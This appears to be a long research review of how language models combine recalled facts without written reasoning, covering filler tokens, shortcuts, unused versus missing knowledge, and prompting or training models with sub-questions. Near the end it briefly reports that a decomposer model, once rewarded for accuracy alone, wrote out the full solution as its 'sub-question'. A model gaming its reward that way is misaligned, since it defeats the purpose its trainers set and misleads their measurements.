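Gemini's 60% depended on filler tokens, which are extra text with no relevant content. Here they were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

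| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Using more familiar facts raised Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%.

The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't turn off this model's reasoning. As a workaround, the prompt included twenty worked examples and the beginning of the model's reply, and any response that came back with reasoning counted as wrong. The model may still have sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text. If so, it should have done well on four-hop questions too, but it scored near chance. Raising the 20-token limit on its output should also have helped if it was reasoning this way,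 but made little difference. The unusual format could equally have lowered its scores.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks reported in *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026) that filler also helps models whose internal states are open to inspection. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Filler also raised the score of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model tested with its reasoning suppressed, from 39% to 48% on adding two recalled facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but filler placed before the question did not help.

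Brauer and colleagues then examined what DeepSeek V3 computed while it processed the filler. When it had to add two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the upper layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. This is the compositionality gap observed in the model's internal computation, since the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

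Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but it doesn't replace written reasoning, because the model can't write an intermediate result there and read it back. On the equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the computation over filler looked like the model's usual single pass spread across more positions. With a chain of thought, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it.

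### Memory and shortcuts

A model may give a correct no-reasoning answer without combining any facts. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Games that year. A model might answer "United States" because the name often occurs near "Scarlett Johansson" in its training text, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

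Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that makes such shortcuts unlikely. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also excluded any question that a model could still answer after they removed the person or place it was about. Of the remaining questions whose parts it knew, GPT-4o got 7.6% right without a chain of thought and 92.8% with one. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, models' scores without a chain of thought were on average about three times as high.

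Their method also casts doubt on earlier measurements of the gap. In the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used, 85% of the pairs of starting points and answers appeared together in a public collection of training text. A model that uses this association as a shortcut can answer correctly without combining facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

But shortcuts don't explain every success. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the linking answer was a country, but 5.7% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. They also studied OLMo 7B, whose training text is fully public, so they could confirm that a question's starting point and answer had never appeared together in it. At some point in training, the model answered 13 of 110 such questions correctly, and in 12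 of these cases it had learned both single facts first.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the January 2026 results suggest that newer models do much better. Most questions in that test link unrelated facts through a number, as the Tesla question does, so few of the pairs are likely to appear together in training text. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Shortcuts therefore probably don't explain most of Gemini's 60%, although nobody can check this against Gemini's training text.

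Invented facts rule out shortcuts, but they can understate what models can do. Balesni and colleagues found that GPT-4o, like Llama 3 8B, scored at chance when it had to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. It could combine them without reasoning if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model trained on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language.

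Zhang and colleagues' explanation would fit the Python example. The second fact, who created Python, probably appeared in many settings in the model's original training data, so its upper layers may have learned to reason from Python to its creator. Balesni and colleagues warn that the total failure on invented facts may be partly an artefact of the set-up, since large models don't normally learn facts this way.

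### Sub-questions across languages

If a model knows the parts but fails the whole, giving it the right sub-questions should close much of the gap. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* with questions whose answers depend on two documents, often in different languages. For example, an English document might identify Shirley Temple as the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film, and a French one might give the government position she later held. The researchers removed any question the models could answer without both documents.

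Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong. This is a share of wrong answers, so it isn't comparable with either form of the gap above. For model A, the same calculation gives 90 out of 120, or 75%. The 18% was for questions and documents all in Chinese. When the languages differed, the figure was 5% to 11%, so mixing languages did not make this kind of failure more common.

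Meng and colleagues then gave the model the two sub-questions one after the other, inserting its answer to the first into the second. In a final call, they gave it both sub-questions with its answers and asked the whole question. On the questions where it had previously answered the parts correctly but not the whole, its average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 7.2% to 39.8%. Some rise was likely with any new prompt, because this group included only questions the model had failed with the first prompt. A more informative comparison is with chain of thought, an instruction to think step by step, which helped less than the sub-questions did, both on these questions and on the full set.

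The dataset supplied the sub-questions, so the model didn't have to find them. Meng and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what decomposition could achieve, not as a method ready for use. They also tried replacing the model's sub-answers with the correct ones. This made a bigger difference on the full set than on the questions whose parts the model already knew, as one would expect if wrong sub-answers limit the gain.

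The opposite was also common. When the languages differed, up to 33% of the model's correct answers were to questions whose first sub-question it had got wrong. Luck alone doesn't explain these answers, because the model's scores on these questions dropped sharply when the researchers added documents on topics similar to the first document's. The model had apparently been using the first document without being able to answer the sub-question about it. A scaffold that requires an explicit answer to the first sub-question could turn some of these correct answers into wrong ones.

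## Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A pencil and a lithium-ion battery both contain graphite, which is typically used in the battery's anode. A model that says they have no material in common may not know what anodes contain, which is missing knowledge. Or it may answer correctly when asked about anodes but fail to apply that fact when asked what the two have in common, which is unused knowledge. The compositionality gap measures one form of unused knowledge.

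### Telling the two apart

To find out whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it, researchers can have the model write questions about the background to a task and then attempt the task under four conditions: with no questions, with its questions unanswered, with its own answers, and with answers from outside sources. If its own answers raise the score, it probably had useful knowledge that it wasn't using. If the outside answers raise the score further, it probably lacked some knowledge too.

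Let D be the direct score, S the score with the model's own answers and E the score with outside answers. The share of recoverable error due to unused knowledge is then

(S − D) / (E − D)

Suppose a model scores 30% when asked directly, 48% with its own answers to the sub-questions and 60% with outside answers. Its own answers add 18 of the 30 points that outside answers add, so the formula attributes 60% of the recoverable errors to unused knowledge and 40% to missing knowledge. Only errors that the outside answers fixed count as recoverable. The model still fails 40% of the tasks with outside answers, and the formula does not identify the cause of those failures.

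If the unanswered questions alone raise the score to 36%, then 6 of the 18 points came before the model had stated any facts. The share is then 12/24, or 50%, when measured from 36% instead of 30%.

### The patent study

*Introspective Growth* (Wu, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison, run at the University of Chicago. The researchers matched computing patents granted in the United States after 2015 with their most similar counterparts, which gave 1.3 million pairs. They asked models whether the two abstracts in a pair described the same invention. The correct answer is always no, because a patent examiner had accepted each invention as new.

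Some patent pairs are very similar. In one, both describe wireless devices that receive a broadcast and reply only if they fail to decode it. One patent adds that the network announces how many times it will repeat the broadcast, and the other adds that the network tells a group of devices which channels to reply on. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all failed to tell them apart. Over the whole test, the 8B model labelled about 70% of pairs identical, compared with about 10% for the 405B model.

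The main experiments used the 8B model and a random sample of 1,000 pairs, or 5,000 in the latest version of the paper. The model wrote six questions about each patent, three on basic concepts and three that required deeper understanding. The questions had to cover general background without mentioning the patent, and a typical one was "What is the primary function of a digital to analog converter?" For the outside answers, a program found ten relevant computer science papers and selected the three passages closest to each question. The model then wrote an answer using the passages and its own knowledge. It judged each pair three times, rating its confidence from 0 to 10, and the final verdict was the one with the higher total confidence.

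Adding unanswered questions improved accuracy, but adding more of them didn't help. Including the model's own answers improved accuracy more, and the gain grew with the number of questions. Answers based on the papers improved it most. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had relevant knowledge it wasn't using and also lacked some of the detail it needed. They plot the scores but don't give the numbers, so the share of each can't be calculated exactly.

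Chain-of-thought prompting with only an instruction to think step by step made no meaningful difference. Adding two worked examples gave a modest gain, far smaller than the gain from having the model answer six of its own questions about each patent. Yet as the reasoning went on, its content grew more similar to the model's answers to its own questions. The two methods seem to bring out similar information, but the questions do so more thoroughly.

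In an ablation, the researchers replaced each paper-based answer with a random passage of the same length from the same paper. These passages also raised accuracy. The real answers were clearly better than the random passages when there were four or more questions per patent, but not reliably better with three or fewer.

The model's own answers had no such control, so some of their benefit could have come from the extra text. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran a suitable control on simple factual questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This improved accuracy over no reasoning, as the filler tokens did in the two-hop tests, from 20.6% to 26.2% on one benchmark and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

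They then extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. The list helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded when given its own list of the earlier kings. This makes it more likely that the self-answers in the patent study also helped because of their content, although recalling a name is very different from comparing inventions.

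False facts that a model states in its reasoning can also lower its accuracy. On the harder benchmark, 41.4% of Gemini's final answers were correct when all the facts in its reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong final answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Wu and colleagues did not check whether their model's answers were true, so false answers may have hidden some of the benefit of its knowledge.

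### Better judgement or fewer "same" answers

A more serious problem with the patent test is that the correct verdict is always "different", so anything that makes the model say "same" less often will raise its score, even if it is no better at comparing inventions. Suppose a model can't tell the difference and says "same" to a fixed share of pairs. The table shows how it would do on a test that also included paraphrases of a single patent, for which "same" is correct.

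| | Says "same" to | Score on different patents | Score on paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% of pairs | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| After | 40% of pairs | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The score on different patents has doubled, but the average is still no better than guessing. Twelve questions and answers about technical details could easily cause this shift, because they give the model more apparent differences between the two patents.

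Wu and colleagues knew that response habits affected their results. They asked about each pair in two ways, whether the patents were the same and whether they were different. They found that all the Llama models were more likely to judge the patents different when the question contained the word "different". Mixtral models tended to answer "yes" to both questions, and Qwen models tended to answer "no" to both. Requiring a correct answer to both versions catches a habit of saying "yes" or "no", but not a tendency to judge pairs "different", because a model that always did so would get both versions right. The self-questioning experiments used the "same" version by default.

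In a test described in an appendix, another model paraphrased 1,000 abstracts, and Llama 3.1 8B had to recognise that each abstract and its paraphrase described the same invention. At first it did badly both on this test and on the one with different patents. A preference for "yes" could explain both results, since the researchers apparently worded the questions so that "no" was correct in both tests. A preference for "same" can't explain them, because it would have helped with the paraphrases.

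Chain of thought with worked examples greatly improved the model's recognition of paraphrases but barely changed its score on different patents. A general shift towards "no" should have raised both scores, so chain of thought probably did something more specific. Wu and colleagues suggest that it helped the model match similar wording. But they didn't run the paraphrase test with self-posed questions, so the result doesn't show why those questions raised the score.

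The comparison with random passages is also inconclusive. With four or more questions, the real answers did better than random passages of the same length, so length can't be the full explanation. But real answers are also more specific to each patent, which could make any two abstracts look less alike, including two versions of the same one.

Changes in confidence have the same weakness. With more paper-based answers, the model's confidence fell further on wrong verdicts than on right ones, and its wrong verdicts became less consistent. Every wrong verdict in this test is "same", so this pattern could reflect either better judgement or just a growing reluctance to say "same".

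Running all the conditions on a mixture of different patents and paraphrases would show whether self-posed questions improve judgement. If they do, the score on different patents should rise without an equal fall on the paraphrases. Until someone runs this test, the study is only suggestive evidence of unused knowledge.

### Were the outside answers good enough?

The formula also depends on the quality of the outside answers. In the example above, E was 60%. If poor sources had lowered it to 50%, the calculated share due to unused knowledge would have been 18/20, or 90%, even though the model's knowledge was the same.

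The sources in the patent study may have been inadequate. They were research papers rather than patents or engineering manuals, and nobody verified the answers the model wrote from them. If answers to up to three questions per patent are hardly better than a random passage, the search probably found little that the model needed. Even perfect answers won't supply the decisive detail if the model lacks the knowledge to generate a question about it, so the study would not detect some missing knowledge.

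Other features of the study bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Answers based on papers averaged 62 words and the model's own answers averaged 38, so some of the advantage of the paper-based answers may come from their length. That would make missing knowledge look more important than it is.

The model may also have seen much of this material in training. About 86% of such papers were available by around October 2024, roughly when the newest Llama models in the study came out, and many of the questions were about long-established technology. Wu and colleagues believe the model had stored the knowledge in a compressed form that lost detail. The model could also have stored a fact in full but been unable to recall it when asked. The test would count this as missing knowledge, because the model's own answer would not contain the fact.

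Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that this happens often. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text leading up to the fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the text, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

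The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about 26% to 34%. Reasoning helped models trained for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference would be expected if reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

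The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but had to pass all four recall questions to count as knowing it. The text leading up to a fact may also have helped a model guess it. Still, models were much worse at recalling stored facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. Obscure technical details in patents may be similarly hard to recall.

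The way a model produces its answer can hide knowledge. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that open models of many sizes answered substantially more questions correctly when they could output only names from a prepared list. The list also gives hints, so not all of the gain is evidence of hidden knowledge.

### Questions from smaller models

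A model that is better at telling patents apart does not necessarily ask better questions about them. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters questions written by models with 1, 8, 70 and 405 billion. The 3B model did best with the 1B model's questions. The 8B model benefited from the 1B model's questions and its own, while questions from the two largest models were less useful.

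"What is" or "what are" appeared in 68% of the 1B model's questions and 44% of the 405B model's. The 1B model's questions were also shorter, averaging 16.7 words against 23.0, and produced more varied answers. A small model's question may only be about what a term means. A medium-sized model can answer that well, and may need to before it can compare two inventions. A question from the 405B model might require that understanding and concern something the answering model can't explain.

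The researchers also found that answers to smaller models' questions were less similar to the patent abstracts, and concluded that these questions brought in more outside information. But unfamiliar information might also make two patents look less alike, so this comparison has the same problem with "same" answers as the rest of the study. The comparison also covers only two answering models. The 1B model couldn't be tested because it gave a confidence of 0 in 94.4% of cases, and the two largest models had little room to improve.

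### Stating the knowledge first

PREP is a simpler way to bring out unused knowledge, because the model doesn't have to write questions. One instance of a model receives the question and states relevant information. A person or program copies this into a message to a fresh instance of the same model, which answers. Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, developed it on 100 questions about materials, such as whether a trash can or a war flag is less likely to share a material with dental braces. The answer is the flag, since trash cans and braces can both contain metal or plastic. The first option was correct in half the questions and the second in the other half, so a preference for one position could not raise the score.

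They tested three models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and also used 200 questions from each of three published benchmarks of everyday knowledge. The table gives average scores.

| Set-up | Materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 58.7% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain of thought | 65.3% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| One instance, one reply | 65.7% | 78.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
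| One instance, two replies | 59.7% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 81.0% |
| One instance, information copied | 64.0% | 78.5% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| PREP (two instances) | 67.7% | 79.8% | 77.8% | 85.8% |

Without any outside facts, PREP scored 9 points above direct prompting on the materials questions, so direct prompting probably left some of the models' knowledge unused. PREP's lead over the other methods is less certain. A single instance that stated the information and answered in one reply scored only 2 points lower, a difference of six answers out of 300. On OpenBookQA, PREP did no better than direct prompting.

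The position of the information in the conversation seems to matter. When one instance stated the information in one reply and answered in the next, it scored only a point above direct prompting on the materials questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that models use information better when it appears to come from the user. In the earlier experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, fresh calls lowered accuracy, but those calls contained only a sub-question, while PREP's second instance receives the whole question.

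Smaller models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the materials questions under any method. They barely beat chance even when the researchers told them what the objects were made of. Their main problem was therefore an inability to use the facts they were given, rather than missing knowledge or a failure to recall it. In the formula, E would be almost equal to D, leaving hardly any recoverable error to divide.

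A model may also need training to state the right facts. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short factual statements for an unchanged copy of itself, rewarding it when the copy answered correctly. Both received the question and a few related facts that didn't include the answer. On one benchmark of multi-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.2% when it answered directly. Prompting it to write such statements first raised the score only to 27.6%, while training it to write them raised the score to 33.1%.

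Training also raised the score when the model received only the question, from 24.2% to 30.0%. Some of this gain could be new knowledge, because the model trained on about 14,000 questions from the same benchmark. But a model trained on a different benchmark also improved on four benchmarks it had not trained on, from an average of 27.6% to 33.9%. On those four, self-ask averaged 36.4% without training. Reasoning models also leave some knowledge unused. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them and found that by default they don't do their best reasoning when recalling facts.

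Huang, Zhong and colleagues, in *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, trained a model on knowledge that it had stated itself. Their version of Llama 3 8B averaged 49.1% over six benchmarks when it answered directly, and 52.8% when it first stated relevant facts and principles. It then wrote its own questions, statements of knowledge and reasoning, and trained on the examples that scored well when checked against reference texts. GPT-4 scored the examples in the first round, and the model scored them in later rounds. After four rounds, the average was 56.5%.

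To check whether the training had supplied new knowledge, Huang and colleagues trained other copies of the model on the reference texts, GPT-4's scores and the general training data, separately and in combination. None of these copies averaged more than 53.9%, while the self-trained model had reached 54.4% after one round, so the new material alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4's ratings of the model's stated knowledge levelled off after the first round, but its ratings of the reasoning kept rising. Most of the later improvement seems to have come from the model using its knowledge better rather than recalling more of it.

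The model still lacked some knowledge. When Huang and colleagues replaced its statements with ones written by GPT-4 or a larger Llama model, its scores rose further. This replacement resembles the outside-answer condition in the patent study, but a stronger model may also choose more relevant facts or include part of the solution.

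## Sub-questions given to weaker and stronger models

A model that writes out its solution to a hard problem usually splits the problem into parts as it goes. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, therefore classifies chain of thought as implicit decomposition. If stronger models do this well unaided, asking them to pose sub-questions should add little. Some researchers say that these models have internalised decomposition.

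The usual evidence for the claim is that sub-questions raise the scores of weaker models but not of stronger ones. The claim would explain this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The stronger model may lack facts it needs, so that no sub-questions would help, or the sub-questions may correct some of its answers and make as many others wrong.

### The same sub-questions for nine models

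Madhwal and colleagues gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models had to answer from memory, without a search engine. In the direct condition, they received only the question. In the all-at-once condition, they received a full list of sub-questions and answered them in a single reply. In the step-by-step condition, they answered each sub-question in a separate call, with their earlier answers filled in.

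The table shows the results for five of the models on two datasets. Bamboogle has 123 questions, such as when the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first location. MuSiQue has 282 questions and is much harder. The "direct" columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the other columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Bamboogle: direct | All at once | Step by step | MuSiQue: direct | All at once | Step by step |
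|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | +18.5 | +26.7 | 9.2 | +7.0 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5 | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9 | +0.4 | −7.8 |

With the all-at-once sub-questions, Qwen2.5-72B answered 33 more Bamboogle questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 only four more. Across all six datasets, these sub-questions raised Qwen's average score by 11.0 points and GPT-5.1's by 0.3. The step-by-step version raised Qwen's average by 12.1 points and lowered GPT-5.1's by 3.7.

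Madhwal and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which the strongest models have already internalised the necessary reasoning. GPT-5.1 got 46% of the MuSiQue questions wrong, so it had room to improve there, but it may have lacked many of the facts that MuSiQue requires.

The test also differs from one in which models pose their own sub-questions. The researchers supplied the decompositions and checked them by hand, so Qwen's gain includes the benefit of being told what to ask. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-72B wrote its own decompositions, and 103 of the 120 inspected were valid. The researchers didn't measure how many questions it could answer correctly using its own decompositions.

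The all-at-once prompt also contained worked examples, unlike the direct prompt. Examples alone can raise scores considerably, as they did for SQuARE, but they probably don't account for most of Qwen's gain, because Qwen gained slightly more in the step-by-step condition, which apparently had no examples.

A more serious problem is that the "direct" condition was not equivalent across models. The prompt asked for a single line containing only the final answer, which left Qwen2.5-72B almost no room to reason. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the problem before writing that line. No condition let Qwen write an ordinary chain of thought. Some or all of its gain might therefore have come from writing "Starbucks" before looking for the date, which it could have done without sub-questions.

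GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points on MuSiQue, or 22 questions, when it answered the sub-questions in step-by-step calls that hid the original question. Its score hardly changed when it received all the sub-questions together, so the isolation probably caused the loss. Hiding the original question also lowered accuracy in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests of a much older model.

### Stronger models or reasoning models

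Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested models with and without built-in reasoning on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. They tested the effect of the instruction "Think step by step", which is much looser than a request for sub-questions.

Five models without built-in reasoning had higher average scores when told to think step by step than when told to answer without any explanation or thinking. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, which could be chance, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, while responses took 20% to 80% longer.

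This supports a modest version of the claim. A reasoning model already does most of what a general instruction to reason would make it do, and many ordinary models do some of it. When Meincke and colleagues removed all instructions about how to answer, most replies contained brief reasoning. A baseline that forbids explanation therefore makes the instruction to reason look more useful than it would be to someone who just types in a question.

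In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, o4-mini still failed 18% of the questions whose parts it could answer, despite its built-in reasoning. Built-in reasoning may also be insufficient for very long inputs, since some of the strongest models gain a lot from splitting them up.

### Elaborate prompts on older and newer models

If a strong model has its own way of working through a problem, instructions that impose a different one could make it perform worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports an example with school mathematics problems. It compares the bare question, a simple request to think step by step, and an elaborate prompt called Sculpting. Sculpting told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show every calculation, and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge.

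| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this the prompting inversion. In one problem, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. With the elaborate prompt, GPT-5 treated "the same price" as possibly meaning the same total and replied that it could not determine the answer. With the simple prompt, it correctly answered $70.

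The rules in this prompt have little to do with decomposition. GPT-5 appears to have failed the lemonade problem because the prompt barred it from using common sense. The study is therefore evidence that a prompt written for one model can harm another, but only weak evidence about sub-questions.

The result for the simple prompt counts slightly against the claim, since GPT-5 made 79 errors with the bare question and 48 with the simple prompt. Some of that drop could be a scoring artefact. The simple prompt asked the model to state its final answer clearly, and the bare question did not. If a reply had no marked final answer, Khan's program took the last number in it, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40.

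The comparison across models is also shaky. GPT-4o's four-point advantage with the elaborate prompt amounts to only four problems, and each model attempted each problem once per prompt. Khan lists the newest model as a GPT-5 preview dated October 2024, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so it is unclear which model this was.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) found that one kind of imposed structure can improve a reasoning model's answers while another can make them worse. The test used eight questions about Hotelling's model from economics, in which competing firms choose where to locate and what to charge. GPT-4.1 mini, a standard model, and GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, answered each question nine times under each of five conditions. GPT-5.2 scored the answers out of 10.

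The table shows the average change from each model's score with no added instructions.

| Added instruction | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| State a framework and commit to it before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against your own conclusions | −0.57 | −1.47 |

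The three-phase instruction is the closest of these to a decomposition, although the model poses no questions of its own. It helped the reasoning model and hurt the standard one, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Singh's explanation is that a scaffold should provide what a model lacks without duplicating what it already does. This is sensible advice but hard to use for prediction, because if the instruction had hurt GPT-5 mini, one could equally have said that it duplicated the model's own planning.

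The effects are also small. GPT-5 mini's score rose on six questions and fell on two, so its average gain of 0.31 could be due to chance. The evidence that the two models respond differently is stronger, because the difference was in the same direction on seven of the eight questions.

On the three questions that required inferring a hidden cause, Singh also counted how often the models identified the right principle and how often they applied it correctly, which is close to the distinction between having knowledge and using it. GPT-5 mini identified the principle in 10 of 27 answers and applied it in 5. With the three-phase instruction, both numbers were 7. The paper describes the gap as fully closed, but the drop in identification accounts for more of the change than the rise in application.

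### Training a model to pose better sub-questions

Telling a model to decompose a problem may also fail to help because the model decomposes it badly. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write their own sub-problems for competition mathematics problems, then solve these and the original problem in a second call. Most of the models did worse this way than with a chain of thought. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 5.6% to 0.4%, and the much stronger Qwen3-4B fell from 42.7% to 40.2%.

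In the tests by Madhwal and colleagues, models of about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B usually gained from sub-questions. The tasks are very different, and the weaker models in these tests also did not have to write the sub-questions themselves. Writing a usable plan can itself be difficult. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters often failed to produce a plan in the required format, while versions trained to reason produced one much more reliably.

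Liang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and successful ones become more likely. They rewarded sub-problems that led to at least one correct solution, and solutions whose final answer was correct. After this training, Qwen3-4B scored 46.1% with its own sub-problems. A copy trained to use a chain of thought fell from 42.7% to 37.5% during its training, which makes the 8.6-point gap between the two misleading. In a longer run on the hardest problems, with the same number of attempts per problem for both copies, the sub-problem copy scored 51.3% and the chain-of-thought copy scored 49.9%.

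Even this small lead matters for the claim, because before training the instruction to decompose lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 2.5 points. From that result alone, someone might have concluded that the model already decomposed problems as well as it could, when it only lacked practice at doing so explicitly. A larger model could also fail to benefit from the instruction for lack of practice, but none of these studies trained one.

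The trained model explicitly answered every sub-problem, as the format required, in only 43% of its replies. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only replies that did so, the rate rose to 92% but the score fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. A good decomposition may therefore include sub-problems that the model is better off skipping.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, to write the sub-questions. They rewarded it when its sub-questions were in the right format and led another model to at least one correct solution in several attempts. The trained model wrote about two sub-questions per problem. For a problem about how many of 50 students belonged to two clubs, one sub-question was how the given information could be used to apply set theory.

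Adding these sub-questions to the prompt at test time raised the mathematics scores of the original Qwen2.5-7B, with no further training of the solver. Better questions led to better results. On average over four benchmarks, the solver found a correct answer in at least one of several attempts on 34.2% of problems with sub-questions from the untrained decomposer, and on 38.2% with sub-questions from the trained one. The solver could evidently solve more problems than it did with its own approach. But the decomposer had received extra training, so its questions count as supplied, and the result doesn't show that the solver could have posed them itself.

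A decomposer can also reveal the answer in its sub-questions. When Chen and colleagues dropped the reward for the correct format and rewarded average accuracy, the decomposer's "sub-question" for the student problem was a complete solution ending with the answer, 5, which a solver would only have had to copy.

The study also shows how a model might learn to break problems down without being given sub-questions. Chen and colleagues had the solver retry problems it usually failed, this time with sub-questions, then trained it on its successful solutions with the sub-questions removed. It averaged 26.5% over eight benchmarks without sub-questions at test time, compared with 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Another copy, which had sub-questions in every prompt during training and testing, led for the first 100 training steps but then fell behind. Chen and colleagues think it had come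 to rely on the sub-questions.

Liang and colleagues saw something similar when they used decomposition only for the harder training problems. The model's ordinary chain-of-thought score was more than 10% higher than after chain-of-thought training alone. So training with decomposition can help a model even when nobody asks it for sub-questions. These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they don't establish how much a model like GPT-5.1 has already gained from such training.

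### When the two answers conflict

Sub-questions can change many of a strong model's answers while leaving its average score almost the same. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct and all-at-once answers differed on 35% of the questions, although its score rose by only 0.4 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5.1 had already gone through the same steps before answering directly. However, some of the differences must be random, since its answers can vary even with the same prompt.

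Madhwal and colleagues sorted GPT-5.1's conflicting answers and found that the sub-questions had corrected a wrong answer in 15.3% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 17.6%. Both answers were wrong in the other 67.1%, which they interpret as cases of missing knowledge. A model tends to repeat a fact it knows, but if it is guessing, it may guess differently when it works towards the answer differently.

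Comparing a model's direct answer with its answer using sub-questions can reveal errors. If the two conflict, a program replaces the direct answer with "I don't know". The table shows how well this worked for GPT-5.1 with the all-at-once sub-questions.

| Dataset | Direct answers that were wrong | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 86% | 63% |
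| FRAMES | 28% | 66% | 52% |
| Mintaka | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 75% | 59% |

A conflict between the answers strongly suggests an error, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct. On MuSiQue, these figures imply that about 30% of the unflagged answers were also wrong. In those cases, GPT-5.1 reached the same wrong answer both ways, either by repeating one mistake or by making different ones.

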